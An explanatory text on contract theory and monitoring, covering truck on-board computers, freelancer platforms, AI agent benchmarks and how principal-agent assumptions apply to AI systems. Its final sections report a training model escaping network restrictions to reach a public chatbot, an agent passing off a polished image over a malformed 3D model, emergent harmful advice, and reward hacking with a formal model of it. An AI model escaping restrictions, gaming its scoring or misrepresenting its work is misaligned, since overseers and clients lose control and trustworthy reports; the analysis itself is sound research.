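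Chief executives often hold shares or options, so their wealth rises with the value of the company over several years. They also answer to a board of directors, which can refuse a proposal or dismiss them. But Prendergast suggested that boards constrain executives very little, which might explain why studies of executives show no clear effect of risk. If chief executives have wide discretion in every company, riskier companies have little more to delegate.

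The founder of a start-up financed by venture capital has perhaps the most open-ended target, because a small company can become worth hundreds of times what investors paid. A large stake encourages her to pursue growth, but it can also encourage reckless gambles. Suppose her company is worth £10 million, owes lenders £8 million, and could bet everything on a new product that would leave it worth either £16 million or £2 million, with equal chances. The bet would reduce the company's average value to £9 million. But the shareholders' part would rise from £2 million to an average of £4 million, because the lenders would bear most of the loss if the product failed. A founder with 30 per cent of the shares would gain £600,000 on average.

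Lenders and investors guard against such bets with covenants, which are promises to do or avoid certain things, such as not borrowing more without their consent. Venture capitalists also commonly take seats on the board, and founders may have to stay for several years to earn all their shares. In a 2003 study of 213 venture capital investments, Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found that contracts often set the founder's share of the money separately from her control of the company, and made both depend on performance. Investors could take full control if the company did badly, and the founder kept or gained more control if it did well.

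## What changes when work becomes easier to monitor?

The choice between a wage and pay for results depends partly on what the principal can observe, and technology keeps changing that. New monitoring tools, from speed recorders in trucks to the logs of AI agents, favour different kinds of contract.

For the salesman choosing between trade fairs and existing customers, paying for results was worthwhile once the swing in value exceeded £400, assuming that measuring his results cost £190 more than watching his effort. If better sales records cut that extra cost to £40, the threshold would fall to £100, giving the shop more reason to pay for results. If a phone app instead made it £100 cheaper to watch his effort, the threshold would rise to £600, giving the shop more reason to pay for effort.

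Technology can also show where people and equipment are at any moment, which makes it easier to find them their next job. This may favour outside suppliers, who can choose among many customers' jobs. Computers in American trucks provided information about both conduct and location, and the two kinds of information affected contracts differently.

### What the trucks' computers recorded

Some American truck drivers drive a company's truck, while others, called owner-operators, drive their own. Until the late 1980s, a company knew little about a truck on the road except whether it arrived on time. Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, explain that a truck wears least at a steady, moderate speed, but drivers may prefer to go fast and spend the time saved resting or visiting friends. Longer trips give them more chance to do this. An owner-operator pays for the wear,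 so he has a reason to drive carefully.

Driver ownership becomes a drawback when the truck needs a load for the trip home. The company's dispatcher often doesn't settle on one until about the time the truck arrives. She can order a company driver to take it, but an owner-operator can refuse. If he signed away that right, the company would have a reason to send his truck on trips that wore out its engine. So the two sides bargain over each load. The driver may waste time looking for other loads to strengthen his position, and the dispatcher may not bother to arrange a profitable pickup that depends on exact timing.

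Companies began installing two kinds of on-board computer in trucks in the late 1980s. Trip recorders, which cost about $500 in 1992, logged when the engine was on, the truck's speed, sudden acceleration and braking, and fuel use. The driver handed over the data when he returned to base. More advanced systems, which cost $3,000 to $4,000, collected the same data but also reported the truck's location in real time and let the dispatcher send messages to the driver. Without these advanced systems, drivers on long trips typically had to stop and telephone every three or four hours.

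Suppose that on a long trip, careless driving by an employee in a company truck does $80 of damage, while bargaining with an owner-operator wastes $50. The owner-operator is the better choice. Now suppose a trip recorder costs $5 a trip and reduces the damage to $10. Using a company truck then loses only $15, so the company should own the truck and employ the driver. On a shorter trip, where careless driving does only $30 of damage, the company should own the truck even without a recorder. On a long trip with a logging trailer, which usually comes home empty, there is no return load to bargain over, so the owner-operator remains the better choice even with a recorder.

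### From owner-operators to company drivers

Baker and Hubbard looked for this pattern in US Census surveys covering about 19,000 trucks in 1987, when almost none had on-board computers, and 35,000 in 1992.

| Usual distance from base | Driver-owned, 1987 | Driver-owned, 1992 | Company drivers' trucks with a computer, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 miles | 8.4% | 4.5% | 7% |
| 50–200 miles | 11.8% | 9.1% | 13–21% |
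| Over 200 miles | 21.1% | 13.9% | 27–35% |
| All trucks | 14.6% | 10.1% | |

Driver ownership fell by about 30 per cent overall, but something other than the computers could have caused this. Baker and Hubbard therefore divided the trucks into narrow groups, such as those based in California that carried food long distances in refrigerated vans. They checked whether driver ownership fell more in the groups that adopted more computers. Permanent differences between the groups could not distort this comparison.

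The main estimates came from the 426 groups that had both kinds of driver in both years. Putting computers in 20 per cent of trucks was associated with an 8 per cent fall in driver ownership overall and a 15 per cent fall on long trips. The fall was larger where trucks usually carried return loads, as in the example.

Companies might have installed computers mainly where they were already moving away from owner-operators. To allow for this, Baker and Hubbard used differences in adoption linked to the type of cargo. For example, insurers may want records of trucks carrying dangerous goods, but that demand is no reason for driver ownership to fall faster among those trucks. With this method, the estimated effect was almost twice as large. They concluded that the computers explained between a quarter and a half of the fall in driver ownership.

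Some of the other results are less clear. On trips under 50 miles, the relationship was reversed, which Baker and Hubbard attributed to differences between trips within the same group. When they analysed simple percentage-point changes across all 3,676 groups, the effect was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. But nearly half of those groups had no owner-operators in either year, so the owner-operator share couldn't fall. The effect was clear when they used another method that included all the groups but adjusted for their small size.

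Fuel records offer a separate check on whether the computers changed how people drove. On long trips, company trucks with trip recorders travelled 0.29 miles further per gallon than company trucks without a computer, while the difference for owner-operators was 0.13. The recorders may have helped mechanics maintain both kinds of truck, but only the company drivers had much reason to drive better once someone could check. With fuel at $1 a gallon, the extra 0.16 miles per gallon would save about $620 a year on a truck driven 100,000 miles. This evidence is only suggestive, because few owner-operators had trip recorders and the gap was significant only at the 10 per cent level. The more advanced systems showed no such gap.

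On trips between cities, drivers generally earned a rate per mile or a share of the revenue, whether they owned their trucks or drove company trucks. The shift to company trucks therefore did not move drivers to a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of ownership and pay as a package would suggest a bigger difference in pay between the two groups.

### The shipper's own fleet or a hired carrier?

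A shipper, the firm whose goods need moving, must also choose between using its own trucks and hiring a trucking company. *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003) found that one of the two kinds of computer made shippers more likely to use their own trucks, while the other made them more likely to hire a trucking company.

Some drivers also help unload, sort and store the goods. This creates a multitask problem, because a driver can unload slowly and then speed to the next stop. A trip recorder shows how long he spent at each stop, which makes it easier to give him both duties. In Baker and Hubbard's theory, shippers' own fleets are better suited to such mixed jobs. A shipper can order its own truck to wait at the loading dock, but it has to negotiate with a hired carrier, whose truck may be due elsewhere. Managers told the researchers they could predict how long a simple delivery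 would take to within half an hour, but only to within two or three hours if the driver had a lot of other work.

A hired carrier's advantage is in filling its trucks. It serves many shippers, learns who needs goods moved, and profits from finding a good return load. Knowing where each truck is makes this search more productive. In separate work, Hubbard found that by 1997 the advanced systems had increased the miles trucks travelled loaded by 13 per cent among adopters.

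Baker and Hubbard compared 2,773 groups of trucks across the 1987, 1992 and 1997 surveys. When one group's use of trip recorders rose 20 percentage points more than another's, the share of its trucks in shippers' own fleets typically rose 2 points more. Replacing trip recorders with location-reporting systems in 20 per cent of trucks was associated with a 3-point shift towards hired carriers. Trip recorders had no clear effect on who carried raw materials and bulky goods, which drivers rarely unload by hand. The shift towards shippers' own fleets was clearest for processed food and mixed cargo. This fits the idea that recorders worked by making mixed jobs easier to manage.

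The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Shippers' own fleets made up 52 per cent of trucks in 1997. Without any computers, the share would have been 53 per cent by one set of estimates and 60 per cent by another. The second set used factors such as how often trucks crossed state lines, because frequent crossings made computers useful for calculating fuel taxes. These estimates were too imprecise to separate the effect of monitoring drivers from that of locating trucks.

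Coase's footnote about the telephone raised the same issue, because cheaper communication can help both firms and markets. Baker and Hubbard's comparison is useful because one device mainly helped managers check how drivers behaved, while the other also helped them find work for trucks. Their two studies are also compatible. A supermarket might hand its deliveries to a trucking company that can now locate every truck, and that company might replace its owner-operators with employees because it can now see how drivers handle the trucks.

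### Watching freelancers by the hour

Employers on Freelancer, an online marketplace for services such as programming and design, can pay by the hour or a fixed price per project. Hourly workers may claim more hours than they worked, while fixed-price workers may skimp on quality. In February 2014, the platform let employers monitor hourly projects with tools such as screenshots and webcams, but not fixed-price ones.

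Liang, Hong and Gu (2025), in *Monitoring and the Cold Start Problem in Digital Platforms*, compared 3,118 hourly projects with 9,344 fixed-price projects from before and after the change in monitoring. If bids rose more on hourly projects than on fixed-price projects, monitoring is a likely reason. They estimated that monitoring increased bids on hourly projects by 27.8 per cent, with most of the additional bids coming from workers without a reputation on the platform. Employers showed less preference for experienced workers, and labour costs fell by an average of 19.5 per cent. Completion rates and review ratings did not fall significantly.

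Before monitoring, newcomers struggled to win work because employers relied on ratings from past projects, which newcomers lacked. *IT-enabled Monitoring in the Gig Economy* (Liang, 2019), an earlier version of the research, separated ratings of effort from ratings of ability. After monitoring began, employers gave less weight to ratings of effort but not to ratings of ability. Screenshots can show employers that a programmer is working, but only after they have hired him. They still needed ratings to judge a programmer's ability before hiring.

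The estimated increase in bids was 17.4 per cent in a conference paper, *Effects of IT-enabled Monitoring Systems in Online Labor Markets* (Liang, Hong and Gu, 2016), and 24.7 per cent in the 2019 version of the research. All three estimates show an increase. The comparison would exaggerate the effect if monitoring drew bidders away from fixed-price projects, but this matters less if most of the extra bidders were new to the platform.

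These results suggest that better monitoring makes hourly contracts more attractive to employers. They also show that better monitoring can help buyers without leading them to hire permanent staff. For example, the shop could monitor an unfamiliar designer during a ten-hour job and never hire her again.

### The drawbacks of watching closely

An employer can't always judge from a detailed record whether someone worked well. Baker and Hubbard could use fuel records from thousands of trucks to detect an average difference, but they warned that the records were no use for judging an individual driver. A truck may burn more fuel because of hills or poor maintenance, so an employer who docked drivers' pay for high fuel use would punish some careful drivers.

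Workers may also concentrate on whatever the monitor seems to care about, which can help the employer. *Conspicuous Monitoring and Remote Work* (Jensen, Lyons and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment with remote workers in Kenya. Monitors' activity was made more visible to the workers, while their pay and the monitoring technology stayed the same. The workers then did better on parts of the job that their pay didn't directly reward. Like the journal's experiment with paying referees, this suggests that checking can keep people from neglecting unrewarded duties.

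However, according to *The Hidden Costs and Benefits of Monitoring in the Gig Economy*, workers ask for higher wages for monitored jobs because they are concerned about privacy. Liang also found that women avoided monitored jobs more than men did, and that monitoring widened the gender wage gap. Labour costs on Freelancer still fell, perhaps because competition from newcomers outweighed some workers' demands for higher pay.

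*Money or Monitoring* reports an experiment at a Chinese car manufacturer that randomly varied the size of new recruits' signing bonuses and how closely the firm monitored them. Closer monitoring improved managers' ratings of the recruits' work but made the recruits more likely to quit. Larger bonuses led them to work longer hours and made them less likely to quit, but didn't significantly improve their performance. According to VoxChina's summary of the experiment, bonuses were more cost-effective than monitoring, and the better ratings probably came from the feedback and guidance that monitors gave. If so, software that only recorded what people did might not have had the same benefit.

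The extra resignations matter for Raith's account of employment, in which workers follow instructions because they want to keep their jobs. Close monitoring makes disobedience easier to catch, but if it also makes the job less pleasant, workers have less to fear from losing it. An employer may then have to raise wages to keep the same authority.

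## Which work can be divided into tasks and bought online?

Coase thought firms exist partly because it costs too much to find a worker, agree on a price and draw up a contract for every job. Online labour platforms have made all three much cheaper. On a site such as Upwork or Freelancer, the shop can post a job in the morning, compare bids from several countries by the afternoon, and pay through the site when the work arrives. If these costs were the main reason for hiring employees, businesses should now be buying a large share of their office work as separate tasks.

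Firms seem to buy fairly little of this work online. Upwork (2026) reported 763,000 active clients and $966 million of business for the second quarter of 2026, or roughly $4 billion a year. American employers alone pay more than $11 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so a hundred platforms of Upwork's size would together handle less than 4 per cent of that sum. The comparison is rough because much of the wage bill pays for physical work that nobody can do remotely, and because firms also buy tasks from studios and agencies they find in other ways.

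Software development and technology has been the largest category of online freelance work. Its share rose from 39 per cent in 2018 to 45 per cent in 2020, while the share of creative and multimedia work fell, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The role of digital labour platforms in transforming the world of work*. AI is now changing the mix. Upwork (2026) reported in its *Future Workforce Index 2026* that new contracts for creative production with generative AI rose 90 per cent in a year, but earnings per contract fell 13 per cent. Contracts for professional services in which experts use AI grew 72 per cent, and earnings from them rose 22 per cent.

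In *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026), Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said that firms are breaking jobs down into "atomic units of work" and moving money from full-time staff to flexible workers. Upwork would profit if she were right, and its results only partly support her. Total client spending and the number of clients both fell 4 per cent from a year earlier, but spending per client rose 5 per cent. Brown said simpler work was moving to automation while demand for complex projects grew. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study conducted with Upwork, likewise found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. The smallest units of work may be leaving the platform while people keep the projects that are harder to divide.

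### Two ways to pay a stranger

For a fixed-price project on Upwork, the client and the freelancer agree on one or more milestones, each with a description and a price. Before work on a milestone starts, the client puts the money in escrow, where the platform holds it for both sides. The freelancer submits the work, and the client either approves it or asks for changes. If the client doesn't respond within 14 days, the platform releases the money to the freelancer. If the two sides disagree, the platform can mediate. Upwork held $193 million in escrow at the end of June 2026.

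On an hourly project, the freelancer runs a program that logs working time and takes a screenshot about every ten minutes. The client receives a weekly bill and has a few days to challenge it. The log helps settle disputes about whether the freelancer worked on a given day, but not about the quality of the work.

The shop might pay a fixed price for ten product photographs because they are easy to describe. It might pay a developer by the hour to find out why the checkout keeps failing, because nobody knows how long that will take. Upwork's quarterly figures don't separate fixed-price from hourly contracts.

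An hourly contract can also last for years, with the client changing the instructions every week. A freelancer on such a contract has ongoing duties much like an employee's, so total spending on a platform overstates how much work buyers have divided into separate tasks.

Buyers on platforms also have to find out which workers are good. For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Amanda Pallais hired 952 randomly chosen applicants for data-entry jobs of about ten hours on oDesk, a platform that later became part of Upwork. She then posted public evaluations of their work, some more detailed than others. The workers she hired did much better afterwards than the applicants she had turned away at random. Among those with no previous experience on the site, earnings over the next two months nearly tripled. More detailed evaluations also helped.

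Pallais's explanation was that trying out a newcomer produces information that every other client can use. The client who hires the newcomer pays the full cost of the trial but gets only part of the benefit, so clients try out too few newcomers. An employer who expects to keep a good recruit for years has more reason to try one out. Making it cheaper to search for workers therefore doesn't remove this drawback of buying each task separately.

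### What makes a task easy to separate

A task is easier to hand to a stranger if a short description contains everything the stranger needs to know. It also helps if the work doesn't depend on other unfinished work, if the buyer can check the result easily, and if the stranger doesn't need access to the buyer's accounts or customer records.

Suppose the shop is launching its own brand of kettle. The table divides the launch into pieces.

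| Piece of the launch | What the worker must know | What it depends on | How the shop can check it | Access needed | Buy it as a task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product photographs | The kettle and the shop's style | The finished kettle | Look at them | None | Yes |
| German product page | The English page | Final English text | Ask a second translator | None | Yes, once the text is final |
| One-minute video | The script and the brand | Name, price and photographs | Watch it | None | Yes, once the script is final |
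| Advertising | Past sales and profit margins | Price, stock and product page | Wait several weeks for sales | Advertising account | In part |
| Changes to the stock system | How the warehouse works | The rest of the website | Run tests, which may miss faults | Live systems | In part |
| Price and launch date | Costs, rivals and suppliers | Almost everything | Mostly with hindsight | Accounts | No |
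| Dealing with surprises in launch week | All of the above | Whatever happens | Hard to define in advance | Several systems | No |

Suppose the web manager's time costs the shop £30 an hour. She could take the photographs herself in 12 hours, which would cost £360. A photographer would charge £200, and she would spend two hours, or £60, choosing him, describing the job and checking the pictures. Buying the photographs therefore costs £260 and saves £100. But if a customer asks whether the kettle's plug works in France, she can answer in less time than it would take to explain the question to a freelancer.

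Suppose the shop saves £100 on each of five pieces of the launch by buying them, or £500 in total. Ten days before the launch, it has to change the kettle's name, which appears in all five. If each correction costs £60 more than it would if the manager had done the work herself, the change adds £300 and reduces the saving to £200. A second such change would leave the shop £100 worse off than if it had never divided the work. Dividing the launch can therefore lose money even when each piece is easy to describe and check, because the pieces depend on one another.

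The work in the last two rows of the table is hard to divide into tasks for other reasons. Setting the price requires knowledge from every other part of the launch, and nobody can list the surprises beforehand for the person who deals with them.

### When the plan has to change

Researchers who wanted large numbers of strangers to work together online first relied on workflows, which divide a goal into small tasks and fix their order in advance. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine followed 22 workers in six online teams that each used a workflow to develop a website or web application. The workflows helped workers see who should do what, but in many cases they also kept workers from changing the plan when they learned something that made it unsuitable.

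The researchers argued that complex work always requires this kind of adaptation, so a better list of tasks would not solve the problem. Six case studies of teams doing similar work can't establish a claim that broad, but the teams' difficulties match those of the Californian paving contractors and Boeing's suppliers.

In *Flash Organizations* (2017), Valentine, Retelny, Bernstein and their co-authors built software to hire freelancers from Upwork into temporary organisations with teams, defined roles and a hierarchy. Because each person had a role, such as designer or team leader, strangers knew what to expect of one another, as they do on a film crew. Members could propose changes to the tasks or the structure during the work, and those with authority over that part of the project could accept them.

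Three of these organisations worked for about six weeks each. One designed an app for ambulance crews to send information to hospitals, another produced a storytelling card game, and the third built a web portal for planning business workshops. All three produced working results, although nobody had fully specified their goals at the start. But the researchers didn't compare them with ordinary employees given the same projects, so the trial shows that the arrangement is possible but not that it costs less than a firm.

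The two studies show what buyers have to add when complex work is hard to divide into separate tasks. A flash organisation hires its workers from a market, but it also has managers, a division of responsibilities and a procedure for changing people's instructions. These are some of the things Coase thought an employer provides. Software made them quick to set up and take down, which weakens the case for permanent employment more than the case for having someone direct the work. But a worker who will leave in six weeks has little reason to learn how the shop's warehouse works, and the software can't easily change that.

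### Freelance projects as a test of AI agents

Freelance projects are also convenient tests for AI, because each comes with a description, a price and a professional's finished work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) includes 240 such projects, among them animations, building plans, games and data dashboards. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who sold samples of their past work to the researchers. The projects took professionals an average of 29 hours and cost an average of $633, though half cost $200 or less.

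The researchers gave an AI agent the client's description and files, then asked human evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The evaluators judged each piece of work as a whole because detailed checklists proved inadequate. A design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. The same can happen under a fixed-price contract that depends on a checklist.

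To make the test fair and repeatable, Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that required teamwork, conversation with the client or access to the client's live systems. They also excluded work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results, and categories made up mostly of open-ended, long-term roles. These rules removed about 20 of Upwork's 64 categories, including project management, customer service and recruitment. The rules are close to the conditions for a good task contract, although the researchers chose them for a different purpose.

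The researchers excluded some tasks for reasons unrelated to whether they were separable. They left out most writing because AI could already do much of it, most legal work because of privacy, and desktop software because evaluators couldn't view it in a web browser. The scores may therefore understate how much separable work agents can do.

In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1 per cent, but The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explained that this earlier figure covered only 218 of the 240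 projects. Fable 5 still led the public ranking, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, in late July. Models released since then may do better.

The increase isn't due only to the models. Brand and Burnham (2026) pointed out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first tests gave agents only an hour and little suitable software. The July tests allowed up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

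The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates were flat or slightly higher for projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but failed at jobs that are quick for a skilled professional, such as transcribing music from a recording. A buyer therefore can't decide what to give an agent just by choosing the shortest jobs.

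The buyer also cannot safely skip checking the work. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, although its 3D model was crude and malformed. An automated judge tuned to match human verdicts on older models passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that people accepted. In the original study, human evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes on average to judge a piece of work, but the agents' mistakes were often glaring, and the evaluators could compare the work with a professional's version, which a real client does not have.

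Failed attempts also cost money. Suppose the shop lets an agent try a $633 project first and hires a freelancer if it fails. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, this saves an average of $100 in freelancer fees. The July tests allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. At that cost, the agent would have to succeed about 24 per cent of the time to break even, before counting the client's time. Many attempts cost less, so some buyers would already gain.

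Agents have made more progress on software tasks that a computer can check. SWE-Lancer, introduced by OpenAI researchers in 2025, contains more than 1,400 Upwork tasks with total payouts of $1 million. The tasks came from one company, Expensify, whose code is largely public, so an outsider could see much of what an employee would see. In the coding tasks, agents had to fix bugs or add features, and automated tests checked the results. The best model at launch solved about 26 per cent of the coding tasks in the public set. In February 2026, OpenAI reported about 81 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex.

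SWE-Lancer also has management tasks, in which the agent chooses among freelancers' proposals and earns the payout if its choice matches the real manager's. This part of management is easy to separate into tasks because someone else has already identified the problem and collected the proposals. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) describes a similar set of more than 1,100 programming tasks, modelled on freelance jobs, that a computer can mark. Automatic marking makes such tests cheap to run, but limits them to work whose quality a program can measure.

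A high score on these tests is good evidence that an agent could fulfil many task contracts. Buyers could then divide more work into tasks, since an agent may be cheap enough for jobs too small to justify hiring a freelancer. Brand and Burnham expected that workers in these fields would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning them, delegating them and checking the results. They didn't expect high scores to show that AI could take over whole professions, because the test projects are self-contained and leave out a company's policies, processes and strategy.

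The instructions in the original Remote Labor Index study included "Do not ask any questions." This makes sense when each project comes with everything the worker needs. But the shop's web manager has to ask which of two delayed products matters more, or tell the owner that the kettle leaks and the launch should wait. An agent could complete all 240 projects without showing whether it would ask such questions or report such problems.

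## Which assumptions of the theory hold for AI agents?

The shop's web manager would report a leaking kettle partly to keep her job, and perhaps because she cares about the shop. An AI agent earns no wage, so these explanations may not apply to it. But the company that supplies the agent earns money, and contract theory applies to that company much as it applies to a design studio.

A shop that uses an AI agent is therefore involved in two relationships. One is with a provider that wants to be paid, saves money by using less computing power, and can be sued. The other is with the software, which the shop or the developer tries to get to do what they want without paying it.

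| Assumption about the agent | The provider | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| It dislikes effort | Holds: computing power costs money | Fails, though a system may still stop before the job is done |
| It dislikes risk | Weaker: a large company can spread risks over many customers | Fails: it has no income to vary |
| It has interests of its own | Holds: it wants profit | Changes form: training may give it an objective the principal doesn't share |
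| It pays for harm it causes | Holds, within limits set by law and contract | Fails: a court has nothing to seize |
| Ownership gives it a reason to invest | Holds: it usually owns the model | Fails: it owns nothing |
| It protects its reputation | Holds: it wants more customers | Changes form: people can keep records of a model, but it may have no stake in them |
| It can hide its conduct | Holds: buyers see little of how it trains and runs the model | Changes form: software can log what it does but not what it is aiming at |
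| It is costly to instruct | Holds: new terms need agreement | Changes form: instructions are cheap to give but hard to make complete |

### An agent without a wage

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that most people dislike work, whereas developers could in principle design an AI agent's rewards to prevent shirking. Firms would then have less need to monitor effort. But an agent that doesn't dislike work can still do too little of it. OpenAI uses the term "model laziness" for a model that stops before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

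If an AI agent doesn't dislike risk, one standard reason for weak incentives disappears, but another remains. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, the best incentive rate can be zero even for an agent that doesn't mind risk. Developers therefore can't assume that the strongest possible reward is best for any measure they have, as they could if risk were the only problem.

An AI system's goals may differ from its developer's, even though she chooses what to train it for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the reward a developer writes down may differ from what she wants, and the system will act on the written reward. Hadfield and Koh add that developers can't be sure what a trained system is optimising. They cite a model that, after further training to write insecure code, also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. Economists can usually assume that a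 worker wants more money and less work, but they have no equally safe assumption about an AI system.

Someone other than the AI agent has to pay for any harm it does, and existing law may not make clear who. Hadfield and Koh explain that principals are normally liable for what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority, and that few legal rules make people pay for harm they couldn't foresee. If the shop tells an agent only to "make $1 million", it is hard to say which actions the shop has authorised. Governments could require a person or company to register as accountable for each agent. They could also let agents hold assets that a court could seize, but this would deter an agent only if its training or instructions led it to protect those assets.

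Ownership motivates people because owners keep the gains from their work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that developers could imitate this by rewarding a system for the wider results of its work. For example, software that tags photographs for a social network could gain reward when the network grows and lose it when there is bad publicity. The reward would cover some harms that a count of correct tags would miss. But it would give the software an open-ended target without the legal liability that restrains a human owner.

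Reputation depends on buyers knowing whose record they are looking at. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems that people have, and that agents might be able to erase or falsify their records. Thousands of copies of one model may work for different firms, so buyers could learn about the model quickly, but the next version may behave differently. The copies may also all make the same mistake at once.

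Software can record an agent's actions in far more detail than a trip recorder could record a driver's, but someone still has to act on the record. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

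An AI agent doesn't ask for more money when it gets a new instruction, so most of the bargaining costs that Wernerfelt described would disappear. The shop would still have to decide what it wants done each day and describe it well enough for the agent to do it.

### Contracts and rewards both have gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an incomplete contract with a misspecified reward function, a rule for scoring a system's behaviour that fails to capture what its designer wants. Neither lawyers nor designers can foresee every circumstance, and covering more of them takes time and money. Contracts leave out qualities that courts can't verify, and reward functions leave out whatever developers don't yet know how to train for. People may also deliberately leave parts of either one open until they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard misspecified rewards as routine and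 largely unavoidable.

The parallel is weaker for contract gaps that come from bargaining. People negotiating a contract may hide information to get better terms, but designers don't normally negotiate with a system over its reward.

A gap can also do more damage in a reward than in a contract. If the shop's contract doesn't specify who pays for repairs, the shop and the studio can settle that later. But a system that acts only on the reward treats anything the reward leaves out as worth nothing.

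Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. It learned its route in an empty room, but now there is a vase in the way. The robot knocks it over because breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention it. She infers an unwritten duty not to break it, which lawyers call an implied term. If she ignored that duty, she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed.

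A general rule to disturb as little as possible wouldn't replace her judgement. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, people may not care about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore proposed building systems that predict whether a community would condemn an action and, if so, count that against it. They thought outside penalties, such as damages or a lost reputation, would be difficult to apply to AI, but that guilt had a natural counterpart in AI systems.

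Part of their contrast between people and machines is now out of date. The robot in the example had only its reward to go on, whereas developers now build agents on language models trained on vast amounts of human writing. Such a model can explain why one shouldn't knock over a vase, and often when an exception makes sense. But an agent may predict that people would object and still give the objection too little weight. For example, the model that suggested an assassin presumably still had the information that murder is wrong. In 2025, Hadfield and Koh still treated it as an open question how to build agents that use shared norms to fill gaps as people do.

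### Training as a piece rate

An AI agent that just follows instructions resembles the contractor on a flat fee in Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1. The AI agent has no reason to resist when the shop moves it from complaints to product pages. However, developers have to train an AI system to work without a bonus, which the contractor was already willing to do.

In much of this training, a system attempts a task many times, and the developer's software scores each attempt and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody pays the system, but the score influences what it does much as a piece rate influences a worker. For example, OpenAI trained a system to maximise its points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to go in circles hitting the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race.

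The same thing could happen to an agent trained to close complaints. Suppose checking each order first closes 70 of 100 complaints, while offering an immediate refund closes 95. Each closed complaint is worth £10 to the shop, but immediate refunds cost it £4 per closed complaint. Checking is therefore worth £700 and refunding £570, but an agent scored on the number of closed complaints would score higher by refunding.

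The shop might pay a flat subscription for this agent and tell it to be careful with refunds. The subscription doesn't change what the agent has learned, and the instruction may only partly override it. An employer can withdraw a bonus that causes trouble, but an agent keeps the habits it learned in training after the scoring ends. Training can therefore recreate the multitask problem even when nobody pays for results.

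Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that developers should sometimes reward a measurable duty less strongly than they could, or not at all. For example, a self-driving car's speed is easy to score but its consideration for other drivers isn't, so a strong reward for speed could overwhelm a weak and unreliable reward for consideration. Designers may also overlook a duty altogether, such as the implied duty not to hurt anyone when a robot is told to fetch coffee.

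In the multitask model, the teacher's duties compete for her limited energy. An agent's duties may compete for computing power, which the shop can buy more of. But skipping a check can still be the quickest way to a high score, however much computing power the agent has.

Few systems fit either the flat wage or the piece rate exactly. Developers also train models to produce answers that human evaluators prefer, or that fit a set of written principles. Such training is closer to a bonus based on the boss's opinion. It can cover more duties than a count of closed complaints, but it misses whatever the evaluators fail to notice.

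### Is some distortion unavoidable?

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) argues that some distortion will occur whatever training method developers use. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score without doing what the principal wants. The paper's main result assumes that good work has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and that the agent has limited resources.

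In their model, the agent acts as if it gave each quality the weight

λr + (1 − λ)w

where w is what the quality is really worth to the principal and r is its weight in the score. The term λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far the score drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the principal's real objective. If the score leaves a quality out, r is zero, and the agent gives that quality less weight relative to its worth than any quality the score includes. Wang and Huang prove that the agent then puts too little effort into the missing qualities, which leaves the principal worse off.

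Suppose speed and accuracy are equally valuable, each improves with the square root of the effort put into it, and the score includes only speed, valued at its true worth. The ideal agent would divide its effort equally between the two.

| λ | Effort on speed | Effort on accuracy | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |

The proof shows that there is some loss in every row, but the loss may be trivial or serious. We would have to measure a real system to find out which row is closest to it.

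Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting, before release, which qualities an agent will overdo or neglect. An agent can put too little effort into a quality even when its weight in the score exceeds its true worth, although Wang and Huang claim that it will always put in too much. Suppose speed, politeness and accuracy matter equally, λ is 0.5, and the score weights speed at nine times its true worth, politeness at 1.2 times and accuracy at zero. Politeness then gets less than 5 per cent of the effort instead of a third, because speed draws effort away from it.

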